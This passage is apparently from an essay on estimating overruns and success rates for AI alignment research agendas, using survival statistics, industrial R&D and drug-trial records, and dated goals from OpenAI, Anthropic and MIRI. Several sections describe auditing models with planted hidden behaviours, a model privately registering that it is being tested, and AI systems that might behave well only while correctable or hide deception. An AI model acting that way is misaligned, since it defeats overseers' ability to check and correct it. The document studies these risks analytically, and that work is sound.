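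The ratio also depends on when it is calculated. After five years, the only success has come exactly on time, so the ratio is 1.0. It rises to 1.25 after six years and 1.5 after eight. If the three agendas still running all succeeded in year 12, it would reach 2.25. Late successes take longer to appear, so finished work in a young field tends to look more punctual than it will later.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses the unfinished cases. Medical researchers often use it when patients drop out of a study. For each date on which an agenda succeeded, the method estimates the chance of getting past that date without succeeding, counting only the agendas still under observation then. It then multiplies these chances. It treats an abandoned agenda like a patient who has moved away, as if the work continued out of the observer's sight.

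| Year | Event | Agendas running just before | Share getting past the event without success | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 abandoned | 10 | no change | 100% |
| 4 | 1 success | 9 | 8/9 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 2 abandoned | 8 | no change | 88.9% |
| 6 | 1 success | 6 | 5/6 | 74.1% |
| 7 | 1 abandoned | 5 | no change | 74.1% |
| 8 | 1 success | 4 | 3/4 | 55.6% |
| 10 | observation stops | 3 | no change | 55.6% |

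The estimated chance of success by year 10 is 100% − 55.6%, or about 44%.

This is well above three in ten because the method shares out the weight of each abandoned agenda among those still running. Each agenda starts with 10 percentage points. After the first team gives up, the remaining nine have 11.1 points each, so the success in year 4 adds 11.1. The success in year 6 adds 14.8 and the one in year 8 adds 18.5. In effect, the method assumes that some of the abandoned agendas would have succeeded too.

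The alternative is to count abandonment as a final outcome. Success and abandonment are then competing outcomes, meaning whichever happens first rules out the other. The observer knew the status of all ten agendas throughout, so the calculation is 3 ÷ 10 = 30%.

The 30% is the share of agendas that succeeded within ten years, counting those that were abandoned as not succeeding. The 44% is an estimate of what that share would have been if nobody had given up. A funder considering an eleventh agenda would normally want the 30%, because the new team could also quit. The 44% is more useful to someone who could guarantee support for the full ten years, but only if the abandoned agendas had the same prospects as the others. The 1.5 is the average lateness of the agendas that succeeded, so it can't help either of them judge whether to expect a result.

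Ten agendas are also far too few for a precise estimate. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

### Why people give up

The Kaplan-Meier method depends on uninformative censoring, which means that subjects who drop out have the same prospects as those who stay. This is probably true of a patient who leaves a drug trial for a job in another city. But researchers usually drop projects because the work is going badly, and funders stop paying for them for the same reason, so the abandoned agendas probably had worse prospects than the ones that continued. If so, the 44% is too high, even as an estimate of what would have happened if everyone had carried on.

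The ten agendas do put limits on that figure. If none of the four abandoned agendas would have succeeded by year 10, it is 30%. If all four would have, it is 70%. Choosing a number in between requires some knowledge of why each team stopped. (Even these limits assume that the other teams gained nothing when a team gave up, for example by hiring its staff.)

People sometimes abandon promising work too. A company may hire away the best researchers because their results are good, or a funder may go bankrupt. Suppose the agendas that stopped in years 3 and 7 had run out of money, while the two that stopped in year 5 had found that their method didn't work. An observer who recorded these reasons could count the first two outcomes as unknown and the other two as failures.

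As before, the nine agendas left after year 3 have 11.1 points each. The successes in years 4 and 6 add 11.1 each. The two technical failures in year 5 keep their points, because nobody expects those methods to work later. When one agenda runs out of money in year 7, its points are split equally among the four that remain. Each then has 13.9, so the success in year 8 adds 13.9. The total, 36%, is an estimate of the chance of success by year 10 if funding never ran out but teams still stopped when their methods failed. It still assumes that running out of money had nothing to do with how the work was going, which funders would probably dispute.

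### Failures in industrial laboratories

Meadows and Marquis recorded reasons of this kind for their industrial projects. Their 144 projects had all ended, and for most of them the project leader said whether the project had succeeded technically and commercially. The researchers then sorted the projects into four groups:

- Miscellaneous failures, which the company stopped for non-technical reasons, such as a shortage of staff or a change in its markets.
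- Technical failures, which the company stopped because of unforeseen technical difficulties.
- Commercial failures, which produced the intended product but no sales.
- Commercial successes, which produced a product that sold.

In the three laboratories with the necessary data, unsuccessful projects exceeded their cost estimates by more than successful ones did. This is some of the best direct evidence that leaving out failures makes overruns look smaller. But it covers only cost, and the comparison divides each group's total actual cost by its total estimated cost, so a few large projects could strongly influence the result.

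The ratio of actual to estimated cost also means something different when a company abandons a project. The estimate was for producing a working product, but the actual cost is only what the company had spent when it stopped. Suppose a laboratory budgets $100,000 for a new coating and gives up after spending $180,000. Its ratio is 1.8, but a working coating would have cost more than $180,000. The true ratio is therefore higher than 1.8, and it may be infinite, since the laboratory might never have been able to make the coating.

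If managers had stopped projects at the first sign of trouble, the failed projects would have cost less than planned. Their larger overruns suggest that managers often kept paying for struggling projects well beyond the original budget. Meadows and Marquis write that most research managers have seen a project whose expected and actual costs kept overtaking each other while the solution seemed close. A research agenda that is still running is therefore not necessarily going well.

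The unsuccessful projects also cost more on average, and firms typically spent over half of their development money on them. That share includes commercial failures, where the research worked but nobody bought the product, so it overstates spending on ideas that didn't work. A funder who wanted a product in use would have been disappointed either way. An alignment method that works in tests but that no AI company adopts would be similar.

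Miscellaneous failures took 27% of the development budget at an equipment manufacturer's laboratory and 10% at an electronics laboratory. Meadows and Marquis explain that a laboratory's staff numbers are roughly fixed in the short run, so a manager who adds people to a late project has to take them from another. The project that loses them may fall behind, or the manager may drop it even if it was going well. If the late project then succeeds, a record of finished work will include its overrun but omit the dropped project.

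The sample is incomplete too, because it includes only projects that had ended. Someone who made the same kind of list for the ten agendas after year 10 would have seven entries, three of them successes, and might report a success rate of 43%. That is close to the Kaplan-Meier figure by coincidence, but it is too high as a forecast of success by year 10, since the three agendas still running had not succeeded by then either.

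### Drug development

Drug companies produce a much larger record of failure. A new drug must pass three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review, and companies generally decide after each phase whether to continue. The trade association BIO and the firms Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors (2021) analysed 12,728 of these decisions in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*.

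| Stage | Share that moved on | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 3.3 years |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 1.3 years |

Multiplying the four shares gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering its first human trial will reach the market. Adding the lengths gives a total of 10.5 years for a drug that does.

Suppose a company had forecast seven years for every drug. Its approved drugs would have an average overrun ratio of 1.5, so the planner's correction would give ten and a half years, which is right for a typical approved drug. But about 92 of every 100 drugs that entered trials would never be approved. A company that budgeted for income from all of them after ten and a half years would go bankrupt.

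The 7.9% success rate does not apply to alignment research. It counts drugs only from their first trial in people, after laboratory work has eliminated many compounds, and companies sometimes stop developing a drug because it wouldn't make enough money. It also leaves out drugs that were still partway through a phase. The record's format is still useful because it gives a chance of success and a duration for every stage. Fox gave Kahneman the same two figures for the textbook teams, but treated each project as a single stage.

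A planner could divide a research agenda into stages too. For an alignment agenda, these might be finding a method, showing that it works on small models, and then showing that it works on large ones. The planner could estimate each stage's chance of success and how long it would take. A 50% chance at each stage would give 12.5% overall. Researchers who are fairly confident about every stage may be surprised by how low the overall chance is.

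### Slow or impossible

The three agendas still running in year 10 are harder to interpret than the abandoned ones. They may be slow, or they may be attempting something impossible. Models that allow for both include a share of efforts that never succeed. Medical statisticians call them cure models, because they used them for cancer patients, some of whom never relapse. With p as before for the chance of ever succeeding, and F(t) for the timing of the successes:

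P(no result by year t) = (1 − p) + p × (1 − F(t))

The first term is the share that will never succeed, and the second is the share that will succeed later. An observer in year 10 sees only their sum.

Two hypothetical fields in which nobody ever gives up show how little we can learn from that sum. In the slow field, every agenda eventually succeeds, but the half-life is 19.4 years. In the mixed field, 60% of agendas are impossible, and the other 40% have a half-life of five years.

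| Share of agendas that have succeeded by | Slow field | Mixed field |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 16% | 20% |
| Year 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Year 20 | 51% | 38% |
| Year 40 | 76% | 40% |

Out of 100 agendas in each field, the expected number of successes after five years is 16 in one and 20 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. After ten years, the expected numbers are the same. The difference becomes clear only later, when agendas in the slow field keep succeeding but very few in the mixed field still do.

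An agenda still running in year 10 has very different prospects in the two fields. In the slow field, it is certain to succeed eventually and has a 30% chance of doing so in the next ten years. In the mixed field, 70 of the original 100 agendas are still running and only 10 of those can ever succeed, so each has a 14% chance of ever succeeding and an 11% chance of doing so in the next ten years. A funder could reasonably continue in the slow field and stop in the mixed one, even though both have had the same success rate so far.

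Statistical software can estimate p from ten years of data, but the estimate depends on the shape the analyst assumes for F. Any p from 30% to 100% is compatible with 30% success by year 10, if the possible agendas succeed at a suitable speed. The timing of successes before year 10 narrows this range a little. A long period without new successes narrows it more, provided that many researchers are still trying. In the ten-agenda example, the last success came in year 8 and observation stopped two years later, which is far too short a gap to narrow the range much.

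This is a serious problem for alignment because the field has so little history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first to work on alignment, published its first research agenda in 2014, according to its *2018 Update* (2018). Even that agenda is little more than a decade old. For agendas with eight-year forecasts, twice as long as those in the example, an observer might need several decades to tell the slow field from the mixed one.

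A planner could ask researchers to estimate p, but the industrial record is discouraging. Staff at one chemical laboratory gave each project a probability of technical success before the company funded it. Meadows and Marquis grouped the projects by these probabilities and compared each group's forecast with the share that succeeded. The forecasts did not usefully separate successful projects from failed ones. An earlier study of the equipment manufacturer's laboratory had found a real but weak relationship. The samples were small, and laboratories may have improved since the 1960s, but researchers' probability estimates need checking as much as their dates do.

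### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". This forecast has the start date and length needed to calculate an overrun ratio, and it runs until July 2027. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed.

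The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use many copies of it, or a great deal of computing power, to solve the rest of the alignment problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, describes the same two steps. Other research agendas might solve the problem instead.

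The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024, OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had not devoted enough computing power to the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do.

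Dividing the team's ten months by its planned four years gives a ratio of about 0.2, which wrongly suggests a very early finish. Leaving the team out would avoid that mistake, but it would also remove a forecast by one of the field's best-known teams from the record. Recording the effort as a miscellaneous failure seems fairer, because the reported reasons it ended were mostly about resources. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get what they needed.

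These accounts come from people who had left or who disagreed with the company, so they may be incomplete. OpenAI might also have given the team more resources if its early results had looked better, in which case the lack of resources would be weak evidence about how the research was going. But nobody involved is on record saying that the team stopped because its method had failed, and ten months would have been a short time to find that out.

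Whether OpenAI kept its promise on computing power may depend on whether the unit is one team or the whole company. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received this, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Two months later, OpenAI told US lawmakers that it was still keeping its promise to give 20% to safety research, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Both accounts could be true if other teams got the computing power. The 2023 announcement supports either reading, since it promised the 20% to "this effort" in one place and to solving the problem in another, and said that many teams would contribute.

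### MIRI's 2017 programme

MIRI began a new research programme in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to a model to improve its performance. MIRI thought systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and wanted a different foundation that people could understand from the start. It also planned to study transparent forms of reasoning and test particular alignment problems in software.

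A year later, in November 2018, MIRI wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of its researchers hoped the work would lead to ways of attacking the whole list of basic alignment problems. They hoped to learn enough before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, but they gave no completion date. Without one, nobody could have calculated an overrun ratio even if the programme had succeeded.

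MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the work had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling it back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

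Soares was unsure why. He suggested that the team might have carried out the research badly, that the subject might be inherently difficult, or that the underlying theory might be flawed. These possibilities have different implications for p. If the team made mistakes, another team could succeed with the same idea. If the subject is difficult, success may just take longer. If the theory is wrong, the agenda may be impossible. The people who knew the work best couldn't tell which explanation was right after three to four years, so an outside observer who has only the dates is unlikely to.

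He also gave a reason unrelated to whether the work could eventually succeed. MIRI believed that AGI might arrive fairly soon, and that slow work should give way to projects with a real chance of mattering before then. A team that expects to need 30 years and thinks it has 15 should stop, even if it is certain it would eventually succeed. Recording that decision as proof of impossibility would make the estimate of p too low. Treating it as a random loss of contact would make the estimated chance of success by any early date too high, because the team stopped over slow progress.

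The programme also did not end all at once. Some staff left, some moved to other work, and some kept trying to rescue it. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon repeats the "largely failed" judgment but adds that MIRI gave the 2017 programme smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022. MIRI also supported its older Agent Foundations work in those years. That work, a more mathematical study of how reasoning systems behave, goes back to the 2014 agenda, and the 2020 verdict did not apply to it. Recording all of MIRI's research as a single failure in 2020 would therefore be wrong for at least one agenda.

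MIRI later made policy and public communication its priorities. At the end of 2024, it still supported some alignment research but thought a catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments stopped the development of the most advanced AI systems (MIRI, 2024).

### Team, agenda or problem

Both cases change category when the unit changes:

| Unit | Superalignment | MIRI's 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|
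| Team | Ended after about ten months, mostly for non-technical reasons | No longer the leaders' main work by December 2020 |
| Agenda | Censored in May 2024, when OpenAI moved the work to other teams | Censored in 2022, after two years of smaller-scale support |
| Problem | Unsolved | Unsolved |

A planner who counts teams therefore has two efforts that ended without success. Counting agendas gives two agendas with unknown outcomes, and counting problems gives one open problem, since both teams were trying to align very capable AI systems. The study of mathematical conjectures had no abandoned efforts to classify because it counted problems, and a conjecture stays open for others after one mathematician gives up on it.

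The overrun ratio can also depend on whether a record counts teams or agendas. Suppose one of the two teams that stopped in year 5 passed its agenda to another group, which succeeded in year 9. A record of the ten original teams would still show three successes and a ratio of 1.5, but a record of the ten agendas would show four successes and a ratio of about 1.7. If OpenAI's other teams finished the Superalignment agenda, the two records would differ in the same way.

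The right unit depends on the question. A funder choosing whom to pay needs the record of teams. The planner with an eight-year agenda needs the record of agendas, including what happened after the original researchers left. A government that wants to know when anyone will solve alignment needs the record of problems, however many teams fail along the way.

Converting a success rate for teams into one for problems is risky, because teams working on the same problem often fail for the same reason. If ten drugs for the same disease each had an independent 7.9% chance of approval, there would be a 56% chance that at least one would be approved. If all ten relied on the same mistaken theory of the disease, that chance would be close to zero.

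The same applies to alignment agendas. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem has a solution, and that each team has a 20% chance of finding it if it exists. Each team then has a 10% chance of success. Ten independent efforts with that chance would produce at least one success 65% of the time. But because these ten teams are all working on the same problem, the chance is about 45%, and adding more teams cannot raise it above 50%.

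## When a research agenda counts as finished

Whether a planner counts teams, agendas or problems, someone has to decide which of them have succeeded. A railway is finished when passengers can ride on it, but research agendas seldom have such an obvious end. Measuring their overruns therefore requires a completion criterion, a test of whether an effort has reached its goal that is stated in advance.

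### Date, cost and performance

Marshall and Meckling encountered this problem in weapons development. People proposing a new system often called it "technically feasible". If they meant only that it broke no law of physics, the claim was useless for choosing what to fund, because it was true of nearly every proposal. If they meant that the system would perform as described at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time, nobody could refute them until they gave figures for both. "Alignment is solvable" is the same kind of claim, because it could be true whether the solution takes five years or 500.

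Cost, date and performance also trade off against each other. The military can often have an aircraft sooner if it pays more or accepts a lower top speed. A project can therefore meet its forecast for any one of the three by accepting worse results on the other two.

Suppose an alignment team plans to spend four years building a tool that finds 90% of the faults other researchers have hidden in a model. After four years, the tool finds 60%. If the team declares the tool good enough and stops, its overrun ratio is 1. If it continues and reaches 90% after seven years, the ratio is 1.75. Progress in the first four years is the same in both cases, so a planner who averaged such ratios would partly be measuring how willing teams are to lower their goals.

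Penalties for poor performance don't fully prevent it. The military punished contractors more severely for poor performance than for delays or extra costs. Even so, most of the 22 systems that Marshall and Meckling studied fell short of expectations in some way, often in reliability, though usually only slightly.

The criterion has to come first because people can otherwise reinterpret the estimate. Marshall and Meckling describe how an estimator whose figure proved too low could say he had priced a different design. Nobody could check, because nobody had built the original design. The two rejected this excuse and treated the figure as an estimate of what a certain level of performance would cost, because the military had used it to decide whether that performance was worth buying.

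A funder can apply the same rule to research. If it approved an eight-year agenda because it expected a method for making models honest, a new way to measure honesty, however useful, doesn't complete the agenda.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change their goal, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth did with his plan. An observer can then record the old goal as unfinished and give the new one its own start date and estimate, so that a team can't avoid being counted as late by redefining its goal every two years.

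### Goals with a clear test

A mathematical proof has one of the clearest tests of completion, since a computer can often check it. Some alignment problems have a numerical score instead. One is training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AI agents that outperformed human researchers on this problem.

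Researchers often score such work by the share of a performance gap that the training closes. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 90% correctly if it trained on the right answers. If the strong model reaches 81% after training only on the weak model's answers, it has closed 21 of the 30 percentage points, or 70% of the gap. A team that aims to close 70% of the gap on these questions by December can measure how far it overruns.

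Anthropic reported on a dated goal of this kind in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. It planned to develop, by 1 January 2027, a way of attacking its own safeguards against misuse that would outperform its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The roadmap had listed the goal by 5 May, and measuring from then gives a ratio of actual to planned time of about 0.7. An earlier start date would raise the ratio slightly.

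Anthropic ran and judged that comparison itself, but an outsider with the same submissions could in principle repeat it. The goal was also close to what Anthropic wanted, which was a system that finds weaknesses in its safeguards. Alignment researchers often have to settle for a goal that is further from what they want.

### Tests that stand in for the real aim

An auditor tries to find unintended faults that a model picked up in training. Nobody has a complete list of these faults, so researchers plant others and test whether the auditor finds them. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models that have planted hidden behaviours, and an AI investigator that can use different auditing tools.

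The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing harder still. A goal of "finding 80% of planted faults" is therefore incomplete without a description of who plants the faults, how they do it, and who uses the auditing tool. The user matters because some tools that did well in tests on their own failed to help the investigator.

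*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports another method that works in controlled settings. The method brings out a hidden behaviour by briefly retraining a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers the behaviour. A team that had promised such a demonstration could call its work finished. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours are as helpful with naturally occurring ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training.

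Some evidence comes from natural cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. One model describes the activity, a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity showed signs that it was being tested, although the model never mentioned this in writing.

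The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods, and the tool also helped AI auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model. That makes it more plausible that success with planted faults carries over to natural ones. But case studies can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural faults the tool missed.

### When nobody agrees on the test

Those cases also show why success in AI safety may be hard to recognise. A crash test is fairly good evidence about real crashes because a car's frame doesn't react to being tested, but a capable AI system might. Suppose researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often. The model may have become more honest, better at hiding deception, or honest only where it is likely to get caught, and the test results could look the same in each case.

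An AI system that behaves well while people can correct it or switch it off might behave differently once they can't, and nobody can safely test whether it would. Methods that work on today's models could also fail on much more capable ones, which might reason in ways that people can't follow.

An agenda to "solve" alignment for systems more capable than any yet built has no agreed completion test. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a four-year goal, faced this problem. Some researchers might accept a long record of good behaviour, while others would want a detailed account of how the system makes its decisions. If a team with an eight-year plan announced success on schedule but its critics were still unconvinced in year 20, the team would calculate a ratio of actual to planned time of 1, and the critics would calculate at least 2.5.

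A planner can sometimes be fairly confident that a research agenda hasn't succeeded yet, but has no comparable way to confirm that it has. For example, if an AI system that its developers had called aligned deliberately sabotaged their work, few people would still consider the alignment problem solved.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

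Taken at face value, this is a small underrun. The company allowed itself about 11 months and took just over 10, so the ratio is about 0.93. But the word "intern" leaves room for several different tests:

| Possible test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them worth a few days of a person's work | OpenAI's own measurements | Met, according to OpenAI |
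| Is preferable to a human intern for most tasks | The opinion of one senior OpenAI researcher in July 2026 | Met, in his view |
| Usually completes a task of four to eight hours without human help | Over half of the successful tasks of this length needed at least one intervention | Not met in the six months measured |

The researcher in the second row is Noam Brown, who told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human intern for most tasks. The figure in the third row comes from OpenAI and covers the months up to July, so the newest models may have done better by September. Someone who had chosen the third test in advance would still have recorded the goal as unmet for the months up to July.

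OpenAI can reasonably reply that human interns need supervision too. Its definition also resembles an earlier one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that, before the deadline, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described the intern as a system that people could give tasks worth a few days of work. The September version keeps that length and adds that the tasks are well defined and that a person directs the work. Limiting the goal to well-defined tasks makes it easier to reach, since many research tasks are hard to define.

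Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The company calls its measurements preliminary. It used an automated classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If failures were harder to classify than successes, the reported success rates are too high. Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably avoided those the agents were likely to fail.

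A date like this may be a target rather than an estimate. Altman said that OpenAI might "totally fail" at the goal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Companies sometimes set a target earlier than the date they expect, to make people work faster. The ratio of actual time to such a target reflects ambition as well as optimism, so a planner shouldn't average it with ratios based on sincere forecasts.

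The 2028 goal has a date but a much looser definition. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying the aim is to have the researcher by then "and define what that means". OpenAI could still define it before the result is known by publishing a list of research problems, limiting how much help people may give, and naming someone outside the company to judge the answers.

### Interpretability by 2027

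Interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also hoped to give models a "brain scan" in the longer term, and said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

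Even the date is ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean by the start of the year, about 20 months after the essay, or by the end, about 32 months after it. If Anthropic reached the goal at the end of 2028, the overrun ratio would be 2.2 on the first reading and 1.4 on the second.

By December 2026, interpretability had become a regular part of Anthropic's safety checks, and Anthropic said that all its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, included evidence from it. When Amodei wrote the essay, his main example of finding faults was an exercise with a planted fault, which several teams found, some with the help of interpretability tools. Regular use is real progress since then, but it doesn't show that the tools reliably find most problems. In the *AuditBench* tests, the AI investigator did best with tools that don't look inside the model.

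Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words. This change may bring the 2027 goal closer, since that goal was about detecting problems, but it looks more like a slowdown for the older agenda of full understanding.

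The models being studied also keep changing. Lindsey reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A tool that could find most of the problems in a 2025 model might miss many in a 2027 one, and Amodei did not specify which models the goal covered.

Opinion about the wider field has swung back and forth. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how a promising way of mapping a model's concepts disappointed researchers in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and lie detectors based on the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

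In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models have one main role after all. Some readers called interpretability nearly solved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work important but saw no reason to think a solution was close. Even a complete list of what each neuron does might not be enough for Amodei's goal, just as a reader can know every word in a letter without knowing whether its author is lying.

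To judge whether Anthropic meets the goal, someone would have to specify in advance which models and problems count, what share qualifies as "most", and how many false alarms a reliable tool may produce. The interpretability team could then record its findings for each new model before seeing any behavioural test results. A year after release, an outside judge would compare those findings with every serious problem discovered by then.

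Suppose "most" means more than half, and 20 problems are known after a year. If the team had found eight of them, it would have missed the goal, and discovering more problems it had overlooked would only lower its score. If it had found 12, it would have met the goal with a score of 60%, but only provisionally, because another 20 unnoticed problems would reduce the true figure to 30%.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with a method that can also estimate how many problems researchers have yet to find. Suppose behavioural testers find 15 problems and the interpretability team, working separately, finds 12, with nine on both lists. The interpretability team has found nine of the testers' 15, or 60%. If it finds problems in general at the same rate, its 12 are 60% of the total, so there are about 20 problems. This estimate assumes that the problems one group misses are no harder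 than average for the other to find. Well-hidden problems might escape both groups, and then the estimated total would be too low and the 60% too high.

The published case studies and planted-fault tests don't provide these figures. On the later reading of the date, Anthropic still has until the end of 2027.

### Milestones and outside judges

Supporters of a fixed correction can reply that nobody needs to define "solved" to measure progress. A funder can divide a vague goal into dated milestones, publish the criterion for each, and ask an outsider to judge the results. The list of Erdős problems that Bloom chose before testing AI systems shows that this can work in mathematics.

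Anthropic's roadmap is a partial example. It has dated goals and a public log of changes, so readers can see what changed. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for other security work. If the phase began on 2 April, when Anthropic announced the projects, and ended on the new deadline, the ratio of actual to planned time is 4.2 using the original deadline and 1 using the revised one.

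In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the main parts of the first project but had not focused on matching physical security controls. It also renamed a second project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it considered the original name too narrow. These decisions may be sensible, but the delivered work differs from the original plan.

The roadmap's alignment goal was harder to score. By 1 October 2026, Anthropic intended to check its training data systematically against Claude's Constitution, a public document that describes how its models should behave. It also planned to assess the models' behaviour using interpretability findings and to validate its methods on deliberately misaligned models. In October, it reported that it had done the assessments but had tested less on misaligned models than planned. It said it had also checked a sample of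 training data, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped making these checks routinely.

Anthropic then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. An observer could record the goal as mostly met, partly missed or withdrawn, and because the log is public, readers can choose between these themselves.

A criterion for finishing can be precise but weak. Another of Anthropic's goals is to develop proposals by 15 January 2027 on how policymakers could target the pace of AI development. It promises to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. This criterion is clear and useful for accountability, but Anthropic could meet it without proposing any policy.

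Outside judges help with some of these problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but recommended that the company's staff surveys use a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. A judge involved before the deadline can ask for such changes while the company can still make them. Judges also need access and independence, and Anthropic planned to publish a proposal on both by 15 December 2026.

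Milestones make it possible to calculate an overrun ratio, but only for the milestones themselves. Suppose the planner's eight-year agenda has milestones in years two, four and six, and its final aim is to detect naturally occurring deception by year eight. The team reaches the milestones in years 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so each ratio is 1.25. Applying that ratio to the final aim gives year ten. But if all three milestones involved planted faults, detecting naturally occurring deception is a different kind of problem and may take much longer, or prove impossible.

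Reaching a milestone can be a badly misleading sign of progress, as happened in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

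If a team can't achieve its aim without reaching every milestone first, then:

P(aim) = P(all milestones) × P(aim, given all milestones)

If there is an 80% chance of reaching all the milestones, and a 30% chance that reaching them achieves the aim, the overall chance of success is 24%. Records of past milestones can improve the 80% estimate. The 30% estimate depends on cases where people later learned whether the aim itself had been met, as they did with the heart drugs. There are no such cases for AI systems more capable than any yet built.

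## What a correction factor for alignment research would measure

At least one alignment researcher, John Wentworth, has published both his private estimate for his agenda and a more cautious forecast that allows for setbacks. He studies how people and AI systems come to divide the world into concepts such as "tree" or "person". He has reported on his agenda about once a year since 2021, so outsiders can compare what he expected with what happened.

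### Wentworth's eight years

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) proposed clearing up basic confusions about what it means for a system to have goals, and then building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working before AGI arrived, and his median guess was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for part of the theory ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

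In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he said his private estimate had been around eight years, based on gut feeling about the rate of progress. He had expected about three years of work on the core theory and five on making it work in practice. He described the public odds as an outside view that allowed for the planning fallacy and "inevitable negative surprises". But he cited no record of similar agendas, so Kokotajlo would probably call this bias correction.

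After one year, Wentworth judged progress to be roughly on track for the eight-year estimate, perhaps slightly ahead. Theory had gone considerably faster than expected and practice slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can be a warning that a theory is becoming disconnected from reality.

He did not have the algorithms yet. He and a colleague had looked for natural abstractions, the concepts he expects very different minds to share, in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world. The search basically failed, although a more limited version worked well on an image-generating network. He had also spent more time than planned on conferences and on training other researchers.

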